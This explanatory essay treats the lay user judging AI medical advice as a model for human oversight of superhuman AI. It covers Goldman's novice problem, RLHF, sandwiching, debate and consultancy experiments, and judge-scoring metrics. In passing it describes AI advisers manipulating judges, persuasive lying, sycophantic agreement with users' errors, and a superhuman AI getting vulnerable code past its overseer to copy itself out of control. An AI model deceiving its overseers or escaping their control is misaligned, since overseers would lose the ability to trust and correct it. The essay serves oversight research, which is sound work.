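# The lay user's predicament as a model of human oversight of superhuman AI

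## How is a lay user of AI like an overseer of superhuman AI?

A lay user of AI consults it on a subject in which they have no expertise. An overseer is a person or system responsible for evaluating an AI's work in order to train, correct or approve it. Once the AI knows more than its overseer, the overseer's position starts to resemble the lay user's, because both must decide whether to believe answers they cannot check themselves. Philosophers since Plato have discussed this problem for lay people judging human experts, and AI researchers took up the overseer's version in the 2010s. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their answers, and those judgments become less useful when the evaluators know less about the subject than the system does.

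Medical advice is the usual example. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI figure cited in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

### A headache, described twice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to go for help. Three groups each used a different AI model. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain.

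Two participants asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about this scenario. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other left that out, and was told to lie down in a dark room.

The user who got the dark-room advice could tell that it was relevant and sounded sensible for a headache, but not that the suddenness of the pain mattered or that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice. Some participants relied on the AI's manner. One explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another, more cleverly, withheld a piece of information to test the AI's suggestions against it later.

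Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case, but the averages are poor too. Given the full text of the scenarios, the three models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had copied every suggestion.

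Failure to judge answers explains only part of this. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message held only part of the relevant information, and an AI that lacks the key symptom may give bad advice to anyone. The scenarios were invented, and the models date from 2024. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI replied that its current models do significantly better on health questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether real users will benefit.

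An earlier experiment tested lay people's judgment without any conversation. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected patients' questions and doctors' answers from a telemedicine site and had GPT-3, already an old model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. Lay readers who did not know the source then said whether each answer was valid. They accepted 95% of the AI answers that the physicians had rated highly, 87% of those that the physicians had mostly rated "maybe" or worse, and 81% of the doctors' own answers. The readers were only acting as patients, with nothing at stake, and the low-rated group includes many doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones. Even so, the readers accepted AI answers at nearly the same rate whether the physicians had rated them high or low.

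The usual signs of care don't help a lay user much either. An audit in the journal BMJ Open put 250 questions to five popular chatbots and asked for scientific references. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* reports that no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts, and adds that a lay reader who sees a neat list has little reason to doubt the text above it. The auditors wrote their prompts to provoke errors, so their error rates are probably higher than ordinary questions would produce. Telegraph India's *Do you use AI for medical advice, health research?* reports that nearly half of the answers were problematic, yet the chatbots were consistently confident and gave few caveats. If good and bad answers sound equally confident, a lay user can't use confidence to tell them apart.

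### Goldman's novice problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the standard account of what a person in this position can do. He addressed the novice problem, which is deciding which expert to believe without having the expertise to check what experts say. He asked whether novices can have good reasons to trust one putative expert over another when the two contradict each other. Goldman traced the problem back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. More immediately, he was arguing against the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a lay person's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought novices could do better, and he listed five kinds of evidence they can use.

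One source of evidence is the arguments the experts give. Most of the claims in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. This makes it hard to get *direct* justification, in which the novice believes the conclusion because they have good reason to accept the premises and can see that the premises support it. A novice may still get *indirect* justification from the way the experts argue. Suppose one expert rebuts all of her opponent's evidence, while he never manages to rebut hers. The novice cannot assess the rebuttals, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that she knows more, which would make her conclusion more likely to be right. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign of greater knowledge, and a dangerous one, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

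The novice can also ask how many other experts agree. Goldman's treatment of this is the most technical part of his paper, and it carries over well to AI. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that expert X believes it. How far this should move the novice depends on a likelihood ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert Y agrees, the novice multiplies this ratio by another:

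P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose X believes H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so learning that X believes H takes a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. If Y is just as good and judges independently, the ratios for X and Y multiply to 16, and confidence rises to about 94%. But if Y is as likely to go along with X when H is false as when it is true, the ratio for Y's agreement is 1, and that agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. However often Y follows X, Y's agreement is evidence for H only if Y is more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong. A user who asks a second chatbot the same question faces this difficulty. The user has no way to work out the ratio for the second chatbot's agreement,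 and the two models may have learned from much of the same text, in which case they will share some of their mistakes.

Goldman's next kind of evidence is appraisal by third parties, including degrees and professional licences. An AI's nearest equivalent to a licence is a high score on medical examination questions. Bean and colleagues found several cases in which a model scored above 80% on examination questions about a condition, while participants using that model on the matching scenario scored below 20%. An examination score measures how the model performs on its own, but a user needs to know whether to trust a particular answer in their own conversation.

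A novice can often find evidence of interests and biases more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI developers also have interests, some of which are hard for outsiders to guess. Bean and colleagues note that a developer may want a cautious model that sends people to a doctor more often than necessary, although they found no significant sign of this in their data.

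Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. He argued that a novice can score an expert's past answers because a claim that only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2001 an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose a fault can see that the car runs after the repair. Since there are usually a great many possible repairs, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Trust can then spread, because experts whom novices have verified in this way can train and vouch for others.

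Goldman admitted that novices only occasionally have access to a track record, and he called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". The student with the headache needs an answer tonight and will find out whether it was right too late for that to help. A lay user also usually has only one AI, while Goldman's novice has two experts, so there is no opponent to expose a weak argument. AI researchers have proposed supplying an opponent through debate, a protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a non-expert person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Later experiments test this protocol.

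### Does it take expertise to use the criteria?

Neil Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Erkenntnis, 2024) argues that Goldman's five kinds of evidence cannot do what Goldman wanted. Levy accepts that they are signs of reliability and that people use them all the time. But he objects that a novice who is really at a loss, and wants them to supply a reason for trust, would need expertise to apply them.

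He argues that someone who has prepared well for a debate will outshine an expert unless the expert is also a skilled debater, so winning shows familiarity with the debate and rhetorical skill. Goldman's own mathematics shows that agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they are independent. But scientists constantly depend on one another for good reason, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy dependence from herding. People who deny climate change exploit this difficulty when they attribute the scientific consensus to groupthink. A novice who turns to third-party appraisers must still decide which appraisers to trust. Both sides accuse each other of bias, and a novice cannot weigh a scientist's need for grants against an oil company's money.

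Levy uses the example of brake pads to argue against relying on track records. If the new pads work, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but still doesn't know whether the car needed them. Similarly, a user whose headache fades after following an AI's advice to spend the evening in a dark room has learned that the advice did no harm this time, but not whether the AI had good grounds for ruling out a haemorrhage.

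Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgment on questions in another. Such judgments are unreliable, and Levy argues that a novice who uses the criteria to settle a dispute between experts is doing the same thing with even less knowledge. He thinks people really use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people who hold degrees from them. Someone who trusts different institutions will reason in the same way and end up believing different people, and the criteria can't establish which of them trusted the right institutions to begin with.

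So Levy would try to improve novices' surroundings rather than the advice they are given. As commerce grew, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, and came to rely on trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation instead. Levy wants similar institutions for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to find than charlatans. He concedes that this is hard to do without giving governments or corporations a power they would be tempted to abuse.

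Levy's argument is strongest for long public disputes in which capable people have reasons to fake the signs of expertise. He says that where a track record is easy to read, the dispute tends not to last. Much of what people ask an AI for is similarly easy to check. A user can see whether a spreadsheet formula works, for example. Levy makes a similar point about ChatGPT, saying that he cannot understand how it functions but can easily see when it breaks down and produces obvious nonsense. The dark-room advice, however, was not obvious nonsense. In cases like that one, his objection seems right, and a list of warning signs would probably not have helped the user.

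Levy also concedes, in a footnote, that choosing between rival answers may take less expertise than producing one, because the chooser can build on whatever the rivals agree about. He makes little of this point, but it matters a great deal for overseers of AI.

### Training an AI on human approval

Overseers matter because their judgments go back into the system. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human evaluator marks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' choices. In the usual version it gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores so that

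P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that evaluators nearly always prefer to another ends up with a much higher score, while two answers that split evaluators end up with similar scores. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The scores predict what evaluators will approve of, without any check on whether the answers are true. This works well as long as evaluators approve of what is correct.

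The readers studied by Shekar and colleagues give a rough idea of what happens when evaluators know too little. Suppose that such readers trained a medical AI, and that they accepted accurate answers 95% of the time and inaccurate ones 87% of the time, judging each answer independently. Given one accurate and one inaccurate answer, a reader would treat both alike in about 83% of pairs, favour the accurate answer in 12% and favour the inaccurate one in 4%. This is only an illustration, because the readers in the experiment judged single answers and never compared two. Their judgements would still favour accuracy, but only weakly, and any quality that sways readers more than accuracy does would outweigh it. Ease of reading could be such a quality, since the same readers found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the AI was accurate.

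Goldman's warning about smooth witnesses applies more strongly to AI than to the courtroom. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that demeanour is an especially poor guide to expertise where people can sell a convincing demeanour at a high price. RLHF creates a similar incentive, because it rewards whatever makes an answer look good to its evaluator.

Developers could avoid some of this by hiring better evaluators, but that gets harder as systems improve. The 2023 survey *AI Alignment* cites the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated, such as summarising whole books, writing long pieces of code and forecasting the weather. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that comparison with the best human answers becomes more expensive as AI systems become more general and capable.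 If a system outperforms the best specialists in a field, developers can't hire anyone who is better at the work than the system.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the AI is more capable than its supervisor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe this supervision as labels, reward signals or critiques. They expect success will probably require "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models". An untrustworthy model may be trying to mislead people, or it may have absorbed a lot of outdated research and bad advice along with the good.

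The obvious place for an overseer to get help is the AI itself, which can explain its answers, criticise them or argue against another AI. This leads to what *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls a dependency trap. People want AI to extend their abilities in fields where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgment in those same fields to be confident that the AI is reliable. Levy's novice, who needs expertise to pick an expert, is in much the same trap.

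### What the comparison claims

A lay user of AI and an overseer of superhuman AI must both get trustworthy information from a source that knows more than they do and whose answers they cannot check. Much of the evidence they have, such as the explanation, the references and the tone of certainty, comes from that same source. Bowman and colleagues describe experiments in which non-experts work with a capable but unreliable AI, and they call the non-experts' situation analogous to the one that people can expect to face with more capable models in future.

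Bowman and colleagues use a medical example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They ask whether a group of people with no clinical training can get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The group could begin by asking the same question in many different ways and accepting only consistent answers that come with reasonable-sounding evidence. This would have caught the contradictory advice about the headache. It would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time, because, as Goldman argues, repeated answers from one source are not independent evidence. Bowman and colleagues say that the technique might not always succeed.

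GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers often use in this work, has a similar aim. The hope was that the questions would help human experts to "reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities" (quoted in *Safetywashing*, 2024). Here the experts are in the novice's position, because the AI is more capable than they are.

Whether a lay user is enough like an overseer for the comparison to be useful is an empirical question. Unlike a patient asking about a headache, an overseer can rerun, inspect and retrain the AI. But the patient could in principle find a doctor who knows better than the AI, and the overseer of a truly superhuman system would have no such expert to consult. The comparison is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that methods that help non-experts judge today's models will also help overseers judge stronger ones. Researchers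 can test part of it now with sandwiching, an experiment in which the model knows more than the judges and less than the experts who later score the result. It is harder to test whether a method that works across a small capability gap, the difference in knowledge or skill between the AI and its judge, will also work across a large one.

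## How can oversight of superhuman AI be tested today?

Testing an oversight method requires knowing which answers are right, and nobody could grade the work of an AI that outperformed every specialist. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using weaker judges instead of a stronger AI.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She gave the example of GPT-3, which had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user might, so people who asked it about an illness did not get the best advice it could produce.

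One of the sandwiching experiments Cotra suggested uses translation. People fluent in both English and French first train a model to translate. Then people who know only one of the languages try to get equally good results, by any method that does not depend on knowing the other. She acknowledged that this restriction makes the job much harder than it needs to be, since a company would use the best overseers it could find.

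She also wanted "fuzzy" tasks, with no simple automatic score. The Go program AlphaGo Zero makes moves that top players might not recognise as good, but it needs no human judge because it can learn from wins and losses alone.

### Three parties and two loops

Bowman and colleagues' version of the experiment has three parties. The expert evaluators can do the task and would make an honest effort to supervise it. The model has most of the necessary knowledge or skill, but does not reliably use it when simply asked. The non-expert participants understand what the task is, but lack something they need to do or supervise it on their own. They may use a wide range of tools and techniques on the model, but may not get help from the experts or consult anything already written on the subject. If they could look up the answers, the experiment would show only that reference books are useful.

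The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts examine it only after that, and compare it with a model they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough, how often it fails and how much harm its failures would do. They want a method that non-experts can carry out correctly at the first attempt, because an overseer of superhuman AI will have only the inner loop.

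Bowman and colleagues' comparison between the non-experts and future overseers also stops holding here, because in the experiment the experts catch the mistakes before they do any damage.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their first experiment. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it, and an answer key replaced the experts, which meant using multiple-choice questions. The researchers argue that keeping the model unchanged is a minor limitation if participants succeed, since people who can reliably get good answers by talking to a model have already solved much of the problem. If participants fail, the result is harder to interpret, because retraining or inspecting the model might have worked.

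Replacing experts with an answer key is a bigger compromise. Without experts, researchers cannot as easily measure how well the model could have done under the best supervision. Relying on an answer key also rules out Cotra's fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or writing essays, which have none. Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked. The researchers admit that this removes a major difficulty of real oversight, which is deciding without such feedback when a method is reliable enough to use.

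Keeping the model fixed also makes these experiments resemble the lay user's situation more closely than the overseer's, because the participants, like lay users, can't retrain the model.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) returns to an open-ended task with an expert evaluator. The model writes a requirements document for software that a non-expert wants but can neither specify fully nor reliably check. The expert takes no part in the writing. The goal is for the non-expert's supervision to come close to what an expert could achieve.

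### Ways to create a capability gap

Early experiments on debate mostly created a capability gap by hiding a text from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) did this for some of its tasks. The AI reads an article, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and any passages the AI quotes. A tool confirms that the quotations are genuine.

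Hiding a text gives researchers close control over what the judge knows, but the judge could often understand the text if allowed to read it. Kenton and colleagues found that all their judges did better when given the article than with any form of AI help. They point out that superhuman AI will probably also be better than people at mathematics, logic and creative work, which an experiment with a hidden text does not capture. Such an experiment also doesn't capture what went wrong in the headache case, where the participant who got the dark-room advice had every relevant fact on the page but did not know which one mattered.

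A time limit has a similar weakness. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the model had the whole text. Overseers will face something like this when an AI writes more than they have time to check. But a hurried reader can still understand any passage they turn to, and with more time could find the answer without the model. An extra half hour would be little help to someone judging a mathematical proof that is beyond them.

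Participants who lack expertise are closest to the lay user's position. For their other task, Bowman and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, some highly specialised. They found it hard to guarantee that participants knew little enough. On each of the two tasks, one of the five participants did far better without help than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories) and also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people, which was reasonable because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who do worse than the model on their own. The researchers concede, however, that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

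Exam questions are also common on the web, so the model's training had partly prepared it for this task. However little the participants know, somebody has to know the answers, so the experiment can't include a question that no human expert understands.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, and recruited people with no expertise in them as judges. It asked judges for their answers before showing them any arguments, and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. This lets researchers separate what judges learned in the experiment from what they already knew.

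Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to AI models, which would be impractical with people. But the judge has to be weak enough to need help and strong enough to use it. Kenton and colleagues thought their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged arguments by copies of itself, it was at no disadvantage unless an article was hidden from it.

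Newer models are harder to use as stand-ins for judges who lack knowledge, because they often know the answers. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, five commercial models picked the correct statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any arguments. To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers wrote false general beliefs into some models' instructions. This is an awkward substitute for ignorance, since a model that sticks to a false belief may just be following its instructions. People also reacted to debate differently than weaker models did, so results from model judges may not apply to human overseers.

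Researchers can also give the AI a tool that the judge does not have. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some of the AIs that argued about school mathematics problems, but not to the judge. Unequal access to tools is realistic enough, but the calculator may have widened the gap between AI and judge very little, because the researchers had a model invent the wrong answers and told it to prefer conceptual mistakes to slips in arithmetic. A calculator does not help anyone explain or expose a conceptual mistake. Giving the judge the tool would also close the gap immediately, but a judge's lack of understanding cannot be fixed so quickly.

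### Non-programmers judging code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment designed to create a wide gap in real understanding between the judges and the AIs. A team at New York University recruited five judges who could not program. Each trial gave a judge a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, one of them a wrong answer made up by GPT-4. The judge had to say which output the function would produce, and could search the web. In half the trials, two AIs argued for opposite outputs. In the rest, one AI argued for an output that the researchers had picked at random.

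The trials with one AI partly tested whether the team had managed to imitate an AI that understands so much more than its judge that it can exploit the judge's ignorance. If they had, an AI defending the wrong output should often have won.

Judges were usually right, both with a single AI and in debates. In the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo, they were right in all ten trials with a single AI and in eight of ten debates. After the team switched to harder code and to Claude 3 Opus, judges were still right in nine of ten trials with a single AI and in eight of ten debates.

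The AIs were bad at defending wrong answers. One function counted the sentences in a text that began with "I", so it returned 0 for "Hello world". An AI that had to argue that it returned 1 appealed to a "metaphorical" reading of the code, and the judge noticed that the AI could offer no solid evidence. Another judge worked through the computation step by step. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. On harder questions, the AI defending the correct output also made more mistakes.

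The team dropped the project in this form. Ten trials of each kind are far too few to show that debate is worse than a single adviser, and the team did not count the result against debate. They concluded that the setting was invalid because they had no AI that could lie persuasively. Without that check, the same figures could have looked like a success, because people who could not program judged code correctly nine times out of ten.

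Later researchers have had to work around the same problem. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, but still required each debater to stick to one consistent line of reasoning because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words. Cotra had already admitted that her projects were not designed to catch a model that seems helpful during training and causes harm later. Researchers have found it hard to produce on demand an AI that is both dishonest and persuasive, which is the kind overseers most need protection from.

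### Assigned and open consultancy

Researchers call the arrangement with a single AI adviser a consultancy. In an *assigned consultancy*, the adviser argues for an answer it is given, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the adviser before deciding. In an *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

Kenton and colleagues use assigned consultancy to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend, is closer to ordinary use because the model is usually right. In their experiments, the model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions that included images. To study open consultancy, they reused the assigned consultancies in which the model was defending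 the answer it would have chosen itself.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. In a consultancy, a single AI defends an answer, the person may ask follow-up questions, and nobody argues for the alternative. For a lay user this is normally an open consultancy, because nobody has told the chatbot which answer to defend. A shop's chatbot told to recommend a particular product would be closer to an assigned consultancy.

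The distinction affects what an experiment can show about users. A judge in an assigned consultancy should be suspicious because the adviser is wrong half the time, but the same suspicion could do harm when the adviser is nearly always right.

### When checking is worse than trusting

The deference baseline is the accuracy a judge would reach by always accepting the model's answer. If the model is right 95% of the time, a judge who does this will also be right 95% of the time. Examining the answers improves accuracy only if the judge then does better than 95%.

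Take an invented judge who accepts right advice 90% of the time and rejects wrong advice 40% of the time. There are two possible answers to each question, so a judge who rejects the wrong one picks the right one. Let p be the share of questions on which the adviser is right, a the share of right advice that the judge accepts, and r the share of wrong advice that the judge rejects. Then

judge's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

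With an adviser who is right half the time, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%. The same judge does better with better advisers, but the advantage over plain deference shrinks and then disappears:

| Adviser is right | Judge's accuracy | Always accepting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 95% |

In the last row, out of every 100 questions, the judge catches two of the adviser's five mistakes but throws away between nine and ten correct answers. In general, a judge beats deference only if the mistakes caught outnumber the correct answers thrown away:

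(1 − p) × r > p × (1 − a)

This condition holds when p is below r / (r + 1 − a). For this judge, the break-even point is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Such a judge would have improved on the open consultants studied by Kenton and colleagues only on the questions with images.

Catching more mistakes would not be enough for the judge in the last row to beat the adviser. Even a judge who caught every mistake, but still rejected 10% of right advice, would reach only 90.5% accuracy with an adviser who is right 95% of the time. To beat that adviser while catching 40% of mistakes, the judge could reject at most about 2% of right advice. With an adviser who is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.4%. As AI improves, a judge must become very reluctant to overrule it in order to add accuracy.

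The real situation may be worse than the example, which assumes that judges catch every adviser's mistakes equally well. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate against wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. They suspect that the questions a model gets wrong when it chooses its own answer are harder than average, which would also make the mistakes harder for a judge to see. *Confirmation bias* cites an earlier experiment in which stronger consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate.

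### What each baseline can show

A judge who always accepted the advice in an assigned consultancy would score 50%, so a judge who scores 65% must have some ability to tell good advice from bad. This makes assigned consultancy a useful test of judgment, but it is a weak standard for comparing methods. The judge hears a case for the right answer only half the time in an assigned consultancy, but always hears one in a debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore say that a win for debate over assigned consultancy proves little more than that hearing both sides is better.

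Researchers can also compare assisted judges with judges who work alone. This shows whether the AI's help is better than none, but if the judge can't see the text the questions are about, almost any help will look good. A judge can also improve a lot with help and still do worse than by always believing the AI. If the invented judge scored 60% alone, the adviser who is right 95% of the time would raise that score by 27.5 percentage points to 87.5%, but the judge would have scored 95% by believing everything the adviser said.

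For a lay user who only wants the right answer, deference is usually the baseline to beat, because accepting the AI's answer is always possible and takes no effort. But a user rarely knows how often the AI is right about questions like theirs, so they can't tell which row of the table applies to them.

High accuracy does not show that an oversight method works. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are fairly truthful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. OpenTrust would therefore be more accurate than any oversight method that relied on a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. If developers trained an AI on such a judge's verdicts, the AI would be rewarded as much for lying as for telling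 the truth.

### Scoring a protocol by what it rewards

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring this incentive directly. They have an AI argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and compare how far the judge believes it each time. Their agent score difference, or ASD, is

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. In the paper's example, a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, which gives an ASD of about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero. If the ASD is negative, the judge is more likely to believe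 the AI when it lies than when it tells the truth.

The invented judge accepts right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. If these figures are treated as the judge's probabilities, the ASD is about 0.41, regardless of how often the adviser is right. A more suspicious judge, who accepts 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, has an ASD of about 0.98. But with an adviser who is right 95% of the time, the suspicious judge is accurate 79.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the trusting judge. A developer training an AI might well prefer the suspicious judge, whose verdicts reward truthfulness more strongly. A patient who needs advice now would do better with the trusting judge, and better still by following all the advice, which would be right 95% of the time.

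Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 mathematics problems with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. They used a version of the score based on squared errors instead of logarithms. When the judge answered alone, and the AI earned its score by agreeing with the judge, the result was 1.24. When the judge read one argument from the AI without asking questions, it was 1.23. In consultancies, where the judge could ask questions, it fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers infer that the conversation gave the AI more opportunity to manipulate the judge. That would be bad news for users who hope to protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, but the demonstration was small and used only one model as the judge, and people may respond differently.

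The score also depends on the assumption that failed at NYU, that a model told to defend a falsehood will do so about as well as an actually dishonest one. Because the score is an average, a protocol could also score well while occasionally rewarding a disastrous lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, because a superhuman AI might need to get only one piece of vulnerable code past its overseer to copy itself out of its developer's control.

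## Can a non-expert get reliable answers by questioning one AI?

The simplest way to check an AI's answer is to ask the AI more questions. Lay users already do this, and it requires neither an expert nor a second AI. Bowman and colleagues tested it in their 2022 experiment as a baseline that more elaborate methods should improve on.

Their ten participants chatted with a language model that the AI company Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other five answered questions from QuALITY, the reading test with stories too long to finish in five minutes. Each person answered 100 four-option questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded the best performer on each task, so the results cover eight people.

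| Share of correct answers | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with careful prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Earlier estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the careful prompting, the researchers told the model to reason step by step, generated 20 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest. On both tasks, people and model together scored about 18 points higher than the model with a plain prompt and about 10 points higher than the model with careful prompting, so these participants beat the deference baseline.

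### How participants questioned the model

On the exam questions, participants learned for themselves to trust the model on facts and definitions, but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for background before asking for help with the whole question. One said this kept them from getting "primed into believing false answers".

In one question, a deed limited all future owners of some farmland to lots of at least two acres, and the participant had to give the legal term for this restriction. They asked the model to define several possible terms, one at a time, and then asked which of them fitted a restriction on lot size. Then they cleared the conversation and gave the model the whole question. The model correctly answered "negative covenant" both times.

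Clearing the conversation mattered because the model tended not to contradict its earlier answers, so one early mistake could affect all the later ones. It also agreed with participants too readily. When they corrected a real error, it accepted the correction and became more useful, but it accepted their misunderstandings too.

Participants who had limited time to read a story asked the model for a quotation supporting its answer, then searched the story for it. This was a real check because they could read the quotation in context without trusting the model. The exam questions came with no text to search, so participants often tested the model's consistency instead, asking whether each option was true or false and clearing the conversation between options.

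That technique failed on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. The model did contradict itself, answering in one conversation that people did the least work when left to themselves and in the next that authoritarian leadership was the least effective. But both answers ruled out authoritarian leadership as the most productive style, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

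The model's help also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often a person is right, got worse on these questions. It improved on the reading questions, because people working alone had been far too unsure of themselves. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, those with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were correct only 88% of the time on the reading questions and 81% on the exam questions.

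Bowman and colleagues do not claim that questioning a model is enough to supervise more capable systems. They consider their results too weak for high-stakes use, because participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible falsehoods they lacked the knowledge to check. They also suspect that simply asking a model does not draw out all the knowledge it contains. Showing participants the right answer after each question probably did not inflate the scores much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

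### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought that the participants' questioning had contributed to their success. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found a reason to doubt this. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.60 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best on the questions where they sent no messages. If questioning exposed the model's mistakes, one might expect more messages to go with more right answers.

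Bowman's team had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model and shared the data with Recchia's team. The difference was larger in that data, with 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones. On QuALITY, conversation length made no clear difference in either dataset.

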